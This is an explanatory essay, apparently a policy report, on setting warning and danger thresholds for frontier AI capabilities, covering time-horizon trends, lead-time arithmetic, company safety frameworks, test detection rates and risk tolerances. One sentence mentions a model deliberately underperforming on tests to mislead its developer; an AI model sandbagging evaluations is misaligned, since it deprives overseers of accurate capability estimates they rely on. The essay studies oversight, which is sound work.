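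OpenAI's loss record is no more reliable as a guide to ability when it is flat. It shows little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. On METR's revised tasks, GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes and o3 about 2 hours, a roughly 24-fold increase. Most of the difference between the two models came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI, lists the failure to capture such gains as one drawback of basing limits on loss.

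The trends in general measures of ability did not change slope in 2026 as the trend in loss did. METR has hypothesized that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to the Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Even when a trend has really sped up, it may not keep accelerating. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), broke Epoch AI's index down by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and each then held steady. On this reading, each company sped up once, probably when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, and the two speed-ups look like one continuing acceleration when only the leading models are tracked. *METR Time Horizons* similarly predicted that growth in horizons would slow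 in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. Growth had not slowed as of November 2026, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year.

### How past forecasts turned out

The trend of time horizons doubling every seven months was too slow. Extending it from 50 minutes in March 2025 gives about 6 hours for November 2026, but METR measured up to 27 hours.

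Some people expected faster progress than occurred. By August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen arguments that seemed reasonably compelling that horizons might already have reached 8 hours. GPT-5, released that month, reached 2 hours 17 minutes. The scenario *AI 2027* missed more clearly. A commenter in a thread by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, read its faster-than-exponential curve as showing models completing four-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. Even Opus 4.5, released late in the year, would have reached only about an hour, using the rule that 80% horizons are a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

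Cotra's forecasts for 2026 seem so far to have missed in both directions. In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. After Opus 4.6 was estimated at about 12 hours in February, Cotra called that forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's November estimate was 27 hours, close to the January forecast. The November tasks were harder, so the comparison isn't exact, and Cotra had doubted that METR would be able to measure the true figure at all. Still, the January forecast has held up better than the revision. The revision relied heavily on the single estimate for Opus 4.6, which had an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

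In biology, most experts in one survey expected AI to cross a capability threshold years later than it did. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of AI-enabled biological risk surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most expected models to reach that level after 2030. When the institute and the non-profit SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 had matched such a team by April 2025.

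The risk may have risen by less than the fivefold increase that the experts' answers implied when taken literally, because a model that passes a test five years early may show that the test was easier than everyone thought. The 2025 laboratory trial also supports a smaller estimate, since far fewer beginners with models completed the core tasks than the median forecaster had expected. Forecasters expected the test score to be reached later than it was, and they overestimated what people could do in a laboratory with a model's help. A developer therefore could not have predicted when the danger would arrive from a correct forecast of the score alone.

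## How early should a warning threshold go off?

A developer that cannot predict when a model will become dangerous can still decide how far below the danger threshold to set its warning threshold. The gap should be wide enough for the developer to finish its safeguards even if a model crosses the warning threshold just after a round of tests, which is the worst time because the developer won't notice until the next round.

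### Working back from the danger threshold

Take an invented developer that tests its models every three months, spends a month analysing the results and needs another 3.2 months to build safeguards. Its lead time is 7.2 months. Models keep improving throughout, so the warning level has to be lower than the danger level by at least the growth expected in that time. It should be lower still if the testers may have failed to bring out everything the model can do. For an ability that doubles at a steady rate,

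warning level = danger level × 2^−(L/d + m)

where L is the lead time in months, d is the doubling time in months, and m is a margin for poor elicitation, counted in doublings. If m is 1, the developer assumes that a model may be twice as capable as its score indicates.

Suppose the danger threshold is a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of skilled work, and the margin m is one doubling. If horizons double every seven months, the lead time covers about one more doubling, which puts the warning level at about 39 hours. If they double every 3.6 months, the lead time covers two doublings and the warning level is 20 hours. A model with a 27-hour horizon, the top of the range that METR reported in November 2026, is below the first level and above the second. Two developers who assume different doubling times could therefore disagree about whether the model has passed the warning level,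 even if they agree on its score, the danger threshold and the margin.

If the 27-hour model is really twice as capable as it looks, its true horizon is 54 hours, and models are 1.6 doublings from danger. At the faster pace, they would get there in 5.6 months. A developer that ignored the result and waited for its next round of tests would have its safeguards in 7.2 months, about seven weeks too late. At the slower pace, models would take 11 months to get there, so the developer could wait and still have its safeguards in time.

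The table keeps the same danger level and margin but varies the lead time.

| Lead time | Warning level if horizons double every 7 months | Warning level if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 56 hours | 40 hours |
| 7.2 months | 39 hours | 20 hours |
| 12 months | 24 hours | 8 hours |

The developer can change some of these numbers. If it tested every month instead of every three, its lead time would fall to 5.2 months. At the faster pace, the warning level would then rise from 20 hours to 29, and a 27-hour model would no longer set it off. If it kept quarterly tests but had the safeguards ready in advance, the level would rise to 37 hours. For a developer that needs a year to prepare, the warning should already have gone off at 8 hours at the faster pace.

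The formula assumes steady growth, but growth can speed up, as it did for OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026. Using the shortest plausible doubling time is safer than using the average of the past few years.

### How much ability might the tests miss?

The margin m is harder to estimate than the lead time, and setting it at one doubling is not cautious. A larger token budget lengthened the best models' horizon on AISI's cyber tasks about sevenfold, a gain of 2.8 doublings. A developer that tested only with the smaller budget would need an m of about 2.8 to cover that difference. With the other figures from the example and the faster pace, its warning level would be under 6 hours. With better elicitation, a developer can safely raise its warning level, because it can measure hidden ability instead of guessing at it.

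The size of m should also depend on whether others might try harder than the testers. Google DeepMind notes that, for most risks, other people may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company puts into testing them. AI research is the exception, because the company does not expect anyone to work much harder at it than it does itself. It can therefore judge how close it is to its AI research thresholds by looking at how much its own models speed up its work. This is a good argument for a smaller margin in AI research than in cybersecurity, but it accounts only for effort, and a model that deliberately underperformed could mislead its developer in either field.

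### Margins in written policies

Companies have used other units for the same calculation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) measured progress in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. A new model has four times the effective compute of an old one if it does as well on the relevant tasks as the old one would have with four times the training compute. Anthropic promised a full round of dangerous-capability tests after any fourfold increase, or after six months of accumulated improvements in elicitation. It aimed to finish the tests and reach a decision within about a month.

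A model could come close to a fourfold increase without triggering full tests, so the previous round of tests had to show that the danger threshold was further away than that. But one good elicitation technique could add as much as the whole fourfold increase, since most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase. Anthropic could not estimate such gains precisely, so it counted them in calendar time.

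The policy also required Anthropic to forecast how much scores would rise before the next full round, and to leave a margin in case someone modified or stole the model in the meantime. If a model was just below a threshold, the officer in charge of the policy could gain time without moving the warning threshold, by limiting further training to less than the usual fourfold step until stronger safeguards were ready.

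For AI research, Anthropic set a separate checkpoint. The danger threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The checkpoint was a model that could handle a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. By the time a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic aimed to have met or nearly met its level 3 security standard, and it would then start testing for the danger threshold. If that threshold corresponded to the 160-hour horizon in the example, eight hours would be 4.3 doublings below it. That would give about 16 months of warning at the faster pace and 30 at the slower one.

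The rest of the policy allowed less explicitly for the time it takes to build safeguards. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would use interim measures, such as blocking some replies or switching users to a weaker model in one subject, and would pause the training of comparable or stronger models until its security was good enough. A developer that is willing to pause can manage with a narrower margin, because it can stop capabilities from growing while it builds safeguards. Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to pause, and without one the margin has to be wide enough to cover the building time.

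METR's template policy has the same fourfold and six-month triggers but adds a cheap stage before them. A developer whose models are well behind the frontier runs only ordinary benchmarks, with thresholds set well below the scores of human experts and leading models. When a model reaches any of these thresholds, the developer starts the expensive tests. Before each larger training run, the developer must also forecast its effects and argue that the planned increase will not take the model past a danger threshold without the matching safeguards. An outside party must approve the argument. The forecast addresses a weakness of periodic testing, which can detect that a model has crossed a danger threshold only after the model exists.

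Margins like these are standard advice. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for one, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) argues that thresholds need them because dangerous abilities could arise unexpectedly. The paper graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes thresholds, was 17%.

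### An alert that stayed on

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are the best-documented warning thresholds in use. The company sets them "significantly below" its critical levels, according to the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). An alert gives a full evaluation round's notice only if ability grows fairly smoothly, so Google also tests when a model makes an exceptional jump. Outsiders cannot check whether the gap is wide enough, because "significantly below" is not a number they can compare with a lead time.

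In March 2025 a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. It had solved 6 of 8 easy, 11 of 28 medium and 4 of 12 hard challenges in Google's main cyber set. Google DeepMind concluded that its models might reach the critical level in the foreseeable future, so it tested more often and sped up work on safeguards. When it updated the model in May, it reran some of the cyber tests and again found the model below the critical level.

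By November, Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, apparently from the same set, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). But it solved none of a newer set of 13 challenges from start to finish, which suggested that it had not reached the critical level. With only the old set, Google would have had little idea how much further the model had to go. Gemini 3.1 Pro (model card dated February 2026) was also between the alert and the critical level, according to ConductAtlas.

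The alert therefore stayed on for about eleven months without any of these models reaching the critical level. This doesn't make it a false alarm, because a warning threshold allows for fast growth and hidden ability. When growth is slower and nothing is hidden, it goes off long before it needs to. In the worked example, a developer that feared a 3.6-month doubling time would set its alarm at 20 hours. If horizons actually doubled every seven months and the testers had missed nothing, danger would arrive 21 months after the alarm instead of 7.2. But an alarm that is already on can't signal further progress, so Google needed the harder challenges to detect it.

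Google's alert for biology is harder to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached it, and Google at first could not rule out that the model had also reached the critical level, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro later did significantly better than Deep Think on a set of laboratory-biology questions and about as well on a virology test, yet did not reach the alert. Google kept its biology safeguards in place despite that result. Google DeepMind had revised its framework between the two models. The old critical level described significant help with scientific protocols that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. The new one describes help that adds expected harm on a severe scale in particular scenarios, which Google considers better calibrated to real-world harm.

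The new definition may well be better, since it relies less on what a model knows and more on what people can do with it. But it is hard to see from outside whether a developer changed a threshold because it was too sensitive or because it was inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and that outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from weakening unless companies publish and explain each change.

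The current framework, from April 2026, leaves these choices to Google DeepMind. The company may test more often or adjust its alerts if the pace of progress suggests that its "safety buffer" is no longer adequate, and it can base alerts on expert judgement as well as scores. This flexibility helps when doubling times change. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that the update is an improvement overall but that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited outside accountability.

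### How tests can miss a crossing

A well-placed threshold is no use if the tests fail to detect that an AI system has crossed it. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this problem mathematically. It puts danger on a single scale from 0 to 10 and spreads tests along it. Each test checks for ability at one level. The result is always negative if the system has not reached that level, and may be negative even if it has. The testers' estimate of danger is the highest level at which any test has come up positive.

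To notice that a system has crossed a threshold at level 5, the testers need a positive result from at least one test above 5. If the tests are equally sensitive all along the scale, the chance that they have noticed by the time the system reaches level y is

1 − e^(−k(y − 5))

where k is the rate of detection per unit of danger. With k at 2, they have an 86% chance of noticing by level 6. With k at 0.5, they have only a 39% chance.

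Bova and colleagues compared these two rates as danger rose by one unit per step. They then cut the rate to 0.1 above level 6, as though nobody had built tests for the most dangerous abilities.

| | Sensitive tests (k = 2) | Weak tests (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Same sensitivity at every level: chance of never noticing | under 0.1% | 8% |
| Same sensitivity at every level: average delay if they do notice | 0.5 steps | 1.5 steps |
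| Few tests above level 6: chance of never noticing | about 10% | about 40% |
| Few tests above level 6: average delay if they do notice | just under 0.5 steps | 1.3 steps |

Without the upper tests, the testers miss the crossing more often, but the average delay hardly changes because it leaves out the cases they miss. If the danger threshold is well above level 6, where there are few tests, even the testers with sensitive tests at lower levels have a more than 80% chance of missing the crossing.

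The opposite mistake is to build tests only for the highest levels. Such tests will eventually show that a model has crossed one, but until then testers see no trend and may take the lack of warning as a sign of safety. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting a limited budget between tests near the abilities of current models and tests for more severe dangers. Google's two sets of cyber challenges did roughly this, since one showed that models were getting closer to the more dangerous abilities and the other showed how far they still had to go.

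Any delay in noticing adds to the lead time. Suppose, only for the arithmetic, that one step in the simulation equals one doubling of the time horizon. An average delay of 1.5 steps would then lower the 20-hour warning level to about 7 hours, while a delay of half a step would lower it to 14. Some delays will be longer than average, so to be 95% sure of noticing, testers must allow 3/k steps, which is 1.5 steps for the sensitive tests and 6 for the weak ones.

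In another simulation, companies spend heavily on tests at first, then cut back as competition intensifies. The early tests keep the estimate of danger accurate for a while. Then AI systems outgrow the tests, and a large error appears just past the threshold, where it does the most harm. The years of accurate estimates make this worse because people have learned to trust them.

The simulation's numbers are all invented, and Bova and colleagues found that they could not yet work out detection rates for real tests. Real dangers also do not fall neatly on one scale. The results are therefore more useful for comparing ways of spreading tests than for predicting how late any company would be in detecting a danger. The simulation also assumes that no test reports an ability that an AI system lacks, so it can show the benefit of more sensitive tests but not the false alarms they might cause.

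### The price of false alarms

A false alarm wastes time and brings in safeguards early. Less visibly, it may also make people stop believing the next alarm. Bova and colleagues list a related obstacle to good testing, which is the habit of dismissing early warnings as false positives and then working to justify the dismissal, especially close to a deadline. A developer that has had several false alarms has a legitimate reason to dismiss another, which makes it harder to spot when a warning is being dismissed for dishonest reasons.

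False alarms can reduce staff's trust in warnings enough to outweigh the benefit of an earlier warning. For example, a low threshold might catch 95% of real dangers but produce six false alarms before the first real danger, while a higher threshold catches 80% and produces one. If each false alarm makes staff 10% less likely to respond next time, they will respond to about half of the real dangers with the low threshold and 72% with the high one. If each false alarm makes them only 2% less likely to respond, the figures are 84% and 78%, and the low threshold is better. These percentages are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI developers, but they show that the right threshold depends on how much each false alarm reduces trust.

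Defenders of early warnings reply that the alarm should trigger only small, reversible steps. Testing more often, asking outside experts to look at the model and drawing up plans for safeguards do little harm if the danger turns out to be distant. Staff are less likely to resent an alarm that leads to a week of extra tests than one that forces them to cancel a release. It also helps to say in advance what would count as a false alarm. Bova and colleagues suggest registering new tests before running them, along with the results to expect if current estimates of danger are right and those to expect if they are too low. This makes it harder for a developer to explain away a bad score.

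The reply is right about the first steps, but some of the necessary work is expensive and hard to reverse. Anthropic expected its level 3 security standard to require roughly 5 to 10% of its employees. That work is also slow, so it has to start early. Better security also protects a company against ordinary theft, so little of the money is wasted if the alarm was false. Filters that block legitimate biology research have no such side benefit, so a developer can reasonably have them ready without switching them on.

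A developer can also respond in two stages, starting with less demanding steps, but the second stage has to follow the first closely. In the worked example, horizons double every 3.6 months and the alarm goes off at 20 hours. If the developer responds by testing every month, it can put off building safeguards until a model reaches 29 hours, two months later. It can use those two months to find out whether the alarm was false. If it waited for a year-long study, horizons would grow tenfold, to about 200 hours, and pass the danger threshold before the results came in.

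## How much risk should mark the line for imminent danger?

The worked example of a warning level assumed a danger threshold, a time horizon of 160 hours. To justify a number like that, a developer has to decide how much harm it is prepared to risk. A risk threshold sets that limit directly, as the highest tolerable probability of a given harm, such as "at most one extra attack per century that kills 1,000 people". A capability threshold uses something a model can do, such as writing a beginner a workable plan of attack, as a stand-in for the risk. Nearly all the danger thresholds that AI developers have published are capability thresholds.

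Older dangerous industries often start by deciding how much risk is acceptable. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung give the example of American aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators regard a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

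### The case for starting from risk

A developer that picks capability thresholds without estimating risk may be strict in one field and lax in another without noticing. Its cyber threshold might allow two expected deaths a year and its biology threshold two hundred. A limit set in deaths or dollars applies equally to both. If a company publishes that limit before it has a profitable model, it will also find it harder to argue later that whatever risk the model carries is acceptable.

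Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies setting thresholds seemed to consider mainly whether a capability could cause a disaster, and much less how likely it was to do so. This can make a threshold too strict, because attackers may lack something they need that the model cannot supply.

The main objection to a risk limit is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might attack. A limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate, which is easy when so much of the estimate is guesswork. One partial remedy is to have different assessors estimate different steps of an attack, so that none of them controls the total.

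Koessler and colleagues conclude that a developer should first set a risk threshold and use it to help choose capability thresholds. They recommend basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because test results are much less uncertain than estimates of risk. Until those estimates improve, they want the risk threshold to be only one input to the choice of capability thresholds.

### From a tolerable risk to a testable ability

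The invented case from earlier, with 100 attempts a year and a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without the model, shows how the conversion works. At that rate, one attack succeeds per century. Each success kills 1,000 people, or ten a year on average. Suppose a regulator decides that AI may at most double this toll, adding one attack per century. Then

highest tolerable chance of success = chance without the model + (tolerable extra attacks per year ÷ attempts per year)

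which is 1 in 10,000 plus 0.01 ÷ 100, or 2 in 10,000.

No test measures that chance directly, so the developer has to break the attack into stages. Suppose 5% of those who try come up with a workable plan, 20% of those with a plan obtain what they need, 5% of those build something that works, and 20% of those manage to use it. Multiplying these gives the original 1 in 10,000. If the model helps only with planning, the overall chance reaches the limit when the share with a workable plan rises from 5% to 10%. This increase is a capability threshold that a developer can test for in an uplift trial.

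The result depends heavily on the number of attempts, the figure people know least about. The last column shows how many people a trial would need in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 5%.

| Attempts per year | Highest tolerable chance of success | Share who may get a workable plan | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 in 10,000 | 55% | under 20 |
| 100 | 2 in 10,000 | 10% | about 430 |
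| 1,000 | 1.1 in 10,000 | 5.5% | about 31,000 |

If attackers make 10 attempts a year, the model can give them a lot of help before it reaches the limit, and a small trial would detect that much help. If they make 1,000, even help too small for any realistic trial to detect is enough to reach the limit. For comparison, the 2025 laboratory trial had 153 participants.

Setting a separate threshold for each ability can also allow too much risk. A model that doubled success at both planning and building would be exactly at both limits, but the overall chance of success would quadruple, and AI would add three attacks per century instead of one.

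The regulator in this example is also far more tolerant than real ones. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which British limits for transporting dangerous substances make an accident that kills 1,000 people unacceptable if it is more likely than 1 in 10,000 a year. With that limit and 100 attempts a year, the model could raise the share of attempts with a workable plan from 5% to no more than 5.05%. Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels are 100,000 times stricter than the British ones. Some regulators are also especially averse to large accidents. Under the Dutch nuclear rule, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely.

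AI developers cannot copy these figures directly, because they come from industries with different benefits and because a model, unlike a tunnel, is used all over the world. Still, a society that held AI to the standards it applies to chemical transport would allow almost no measurable uplift.

### Where companies draw the line

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyber thresholds in companies' safety frameworks as they stood in 2025. The table sorts some of those thresholds by what the model can do, whom it helps, and what baseline it is compared with.

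| Developer | What the model can do | For whom | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | Automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or find and exploit useful flaws automatically | Not stated | Existing bottlenecks to larger operations |
| Google DeepMind | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amazon | Find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | Someone with undergraduate-level knowledge | Other public research and tools |
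| Microsoft ("Critical") | Exploit major flaws, or carry out new strategies against hardened targets | A low-skilled attacker for the flaws, well-resourced experts for the strategies | Not stated |
| Magic | Make finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure at least 10 times cheaper | A malicious expert | The cost without the model |
| Meta | Break into a well-protected company network from start to finish | Not stated | Black-market prices |

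OpenAI also has a "Critical" level above "High". The wording of the thresholds is often vague. Microsoft's refer to "meaningful" uplift and Amazon's to "material" uplift, and as Jackson and colleagues point out, a company can decide what such words mean after it has seen the results. When a threshold doesn't specify the attacker's skill, testers do not know whether to pair the model with a beginner or an expert, and that choice can determine whether the model crosses the threshold. The thresholds are also yes-or-no cut-offs, so a model just below the line counts as safe and one just above it as dangerous, although the evidence may barely distinguish them.

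Magic's tenfold figure shows that a company can put a number in a threshold. OpenAI's 2023 draft also had one, suggesting that a model might be high-risk if it more than halved the time operators needed for key tasks. The company later dropped that number, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why. Neither number is an estimate of risk, since making attacks ten times cheaper does a lot of harm only if price is what holds attackers back.

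Jackson and colleagues also think companies focus too much on spectacular attacks and neglect common ones that AI makes easier. An industry group counted about 275,000 phishing attacks (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025, though the count does not show how much of the rise came from AI. The disagreement is partly about what frameworks are for. The Frontier Model Forum says its members' frameworks typically cover a narrow set of severe and irreversible risks, so they leave out most phishing by design, but the complaint about vague wording still applies to the risks they do cover.

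### Why the numbers are missing

Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 and found that none stated the risk it would tolerate as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI and xAI each specified a severity but no probability. xAI's was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for quantitative capability thresholds, and none had a measurable threshold for its safeguards, such as keeping the success rate of attempts to bypass them below 1%. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

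These grades assess companies' written frameworks, not their conduct, and some of the frameworks have since changed. SaferAI, the graders' organisation, also helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third.

Several companies had already explained the gap in their frameworks by saying that the science is too immature. Google DeepMind called its thresholds for misaligned models exploratory and therefore gave them no explicit criteria for acceptable risk. Cohere excluded some dangers because it considered studies of their likelihood methodologically limited. Meta hoped that publishing its approach would encourage research on quantifying risks.

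The grades partly support this defence. A company that copied the best practice in the industry would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. Companies could therefore fix much of their governance by copying one another, but good methods for measuring risk may not exist yet.

A company can say what risk it would accept even if its tests are immature, just as a town can set a speed limit before it owns an accurate speed camera. How accurate the tests have to be depends on the risk the company accepts, in the same way that the number of people a trial needs depends on the size of the increase it has to detect.

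### Building an estimate from uncertain parts

Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to make estimates while the evidence is still poor. A Bayesian network is a diagram of the factors that lead to an outcome, with arrows showing which factors influence which, and a probability for each state a factor can be in. Their example is phishing, and a small version with mostly invented numbers shows how the method works.

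The analyst first breaks a vague threshold into measurable factors. For example, "The model makes phishing much more effective" might be split into how well written the messages are, whether they get past the email filter, and whether the recipient clicks. The analyst then draws arrows from the first factor to the other two, because better writing affects both the filter and the recipient.

The next step is to fill in the probabilities. The click rates below come from an experiment that Jackson and colleagues cite, in which people clicked on 54% of messages from an automated AI system and 12% of ordinary ones. The other figures are made up.

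| Quality of message | Share of messages | Gets past the filter | Recipient clicks if it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 20% | 12% |
| Expert | 30% | 40% | 54% |

Multiplying along each row and adding the results gives the chance that a message succeeds, which is 8%.

Suppose the 30% was an expert's guess that the analyst trusts about as much as a sample of 20 messages in which 6 were expert-quality. Testers then have a new model write 80 messages, and 74 are expert-quality. Adding the two samples gives 80 out of 100, so the analyst raises the estimate from 30% to 80%, and the chance of success rises to 18%. If the analyst had set the threshold at 15%, the new model would have crossed it.

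An analyst can use the same network to reason backwards from a rise in successful attacks to its likely cause. With the original figures, 79% of the messages that succeed are expert-quality. The analyst can also change one number at a time. Even if every message were expert-quality, the chance of success would rise only from 18% to 22%. But a better filter that let through 20% of expert messages instead of 40% would cut it to 9%. So the developer would learn more by testing the model against real filters than by grading its prose again.

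Jackson and colleagues have built only toy versions of the network, and a real one would need many more factors. They acknowledge that no standard method exists for turning a test score into a probability, that data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, and that security firms may exaggerate threats to sell products. The network also goes out of date unless someone maintains it. No one can check it against past catastrophes, though researchers have built similar networks for other rare accidents, such as ship collisions and cascading failures in chemical plants.

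For now, the method is better for finding the source of a disagreement than for settling whether a model is too dangerous. Two analysts who disagree about a model can find which number they differ on and whether the difference matters, but they cannot use the network to decide where to put the 15%. The paper's sample threshold still refers to a "rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape", and Jackson and colleagues concede that it keeps some of the faults they criticise in companies' thresholds.

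### Compared with what?

All these calculations also depend on the baseline. Williams and colleagues list several possible baselines, including human performance, the world at an earlier date and the company's previous model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* sorts baselines by whether they include modern AI.

Neither kind of baseline works well alone. In the earlier example, a comparison with no AI attributes ten extra successes per 10,000 attempts to the new model, although existing models would allow seven of them even if its developer never released it. A comparison with existing models attributes only three to it, but under that baseline the total can rise gradually from one release to the next.

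Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, according to Stelling and colleagues. If two companies had equally dangerous models, each could truthfully say that its own was not unique. Koessler and colleagues describe another problem, in which companies take account of the models they expect rivals to release, and each behaves recklessly partly because it assumes the others will.

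Under the Anthropic policy that Stelling and colleagues graded, the company could lower its safeguards if a rival's equally capable model lacked them. But it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to act.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that published weights cannot be recalled. If a developer publishes weights because a rival offers a similar service, the danger may remain after the rival has fixed or withdrawn its own model. Raman and colleagues would not let a developer justify an open release by comparing it with its previous release.

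A better approach is to use both baselines for different questions. Comparison with existing models shows what one release would change, while comparison with a world without AI shows how much danger has built up. A regulator could cap that total. American regulators set a rough precedent for rocket launches when they replaced separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast with a single limit on the three combined.

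A cap on total risk could already be broken before a new model appears, though. In the example, with 100 attempts a year, the existing models already add seven attacks per century, which exceeds a cap of one per century. The new model's developer could fairly object that refusing this one release would leave most of the danger in place. Only someone with authority over all the developers could bring the total down.

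### Berkeley's cautious line

Raman and colleagues, like Jackson and colleagues, wrote for the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. They propose thresholds for eight kinds of risk, including weapons, cyberattacks, discrimination and economic disruption. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they would call the risk intolerable once a model is substantially more useful to an attacker than the internet, scientific literature and technical manuals. Because this compares the model with a world without AI, the threshold would not move as rival models improved.

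They deliberately set the line low, at "substantial" rather than "severe" help. For a model whose weights the developer plans to publish, they suggest a limit perhaps halfway to the level of a human expert. They would also leave safeguards out of some thresholds, because users could get around nearly all the safeguards of the time. But they do not treat every measurable effect as intolerable, because that would give developers a reason to run tests too weak to find anything. A small effect, such as a 10% gain in accuracy, should lead to further investigation.

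Raman and colleagues offer two ways to compare an uncertain result with a threshold. A developer can check whether its best estimate is below the threshold, or whether the top of the confidence interval is. The choice would have mattered in the 2025 laboratory trial if the threshold had been a doubling of beginners' success. The best estimate was 0.79 times the success rate without models, but the interval ran up to 2.62 times. The models would have passed under the first rule, but the result would have been inconclusive under the second, and Raman and colleagues would want a larger trial.

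Their caution makes sense when a missed danger could kill thousands of people, but it makes a danger threshold harder to distinguish from a warning threshold. They put a safety margin inside the line that marks intolerable risk. A developer that then set its warning threshold well below that line would be counting the same uncertainty twice. It would be clearer to set the danger threshold at the level of real danger and keep the whole margin between the two thresholds, so that other people can see how large it is.

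Another problem is that Raman and colleagues define "substantially" only as "something greater than detectable", so a larger trial, which can detect smaller effects, could change what counts as substantial. Jackson and colleagues, several of whom worked on both papers, later found the same fault in company thresholds.

### Who should decide

Companies currently set the line for imminent danger, mostly without explaining how. Stelling and colleagues found no company that documented a process for setting its risk tolerance, and almost none that sought outside guidance or public input on it. The people who would suffer from a catastrophe have little say. Jackson and colleagues compare this with other risks that people do not choose to run, where public opinion can be slow to change safety standards.

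Koessler and colleagues think regulators should set the limit because they have more legitimacy than companies and better incentives. A company gains from releasing a model, while most of the harm would fall on others. In a survey cited by Raman and colleagues, between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set such thresholds. Raman and colleagues also want to involve people from outside AI, including human rights specialists, national security specialists, and the communities most at risk. Countries may reasonably choose different limits, since damage that a rich country can repair might be catastrophic for a poor one.

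A regulator would still need a basis for choosing the limit. Most regulators have copied limits from other industries or countries, and few have systematically weighed costs against benefits. Shipping regulators tried to do so by calculating how much benefit aviation provides for each death it risks, then applying the same ratio to ships. They measured benefit by company revenue, which would be a poor guide for AI because it may not reflect the value of a scientific discovery.

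Governments could decide how much risk is tolerable while companies measure what their models can do. This would address the strongest argument for leaving the decision with companies, which is that regulators know less about the models. A government could set the tolerable number of extra attacks and estimate how many people would try, using intelligence that companies do not have. The developer would then measure how much its model helps, and outside testers would check the result. Companies then could not make their models look acceptable by assuming that few people would attack.

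## What should a developer do when it cannot rule danger out?

Even if a government has decided how much risk is tolerable, a developer's tests may not show whether a new model exceeds that limit. The developer then risks either adding unnecessary safeguards or omitting essential ones. Its choice should depend on how likely the model is to be dangerous and how much worse one mistake would be than the other.

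### A rule for acting under doubt

Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, C the cost of acting needlessly, and D the loss from failing to act when the danger is real. If the developer acts, it makes a mistake only if the model is safe, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × C. If it does nothing, it makes a mistake only if the model is dangerous, so its expected loss is p × D. Acting is better when p × D is larger than (1 − p) × C, which simplifies to

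p > C ÷ (C + D)

If missing a real danger is 99 times as bad as taking a needless precaution, the developer should act whenever the probability of danger is above 1%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%.

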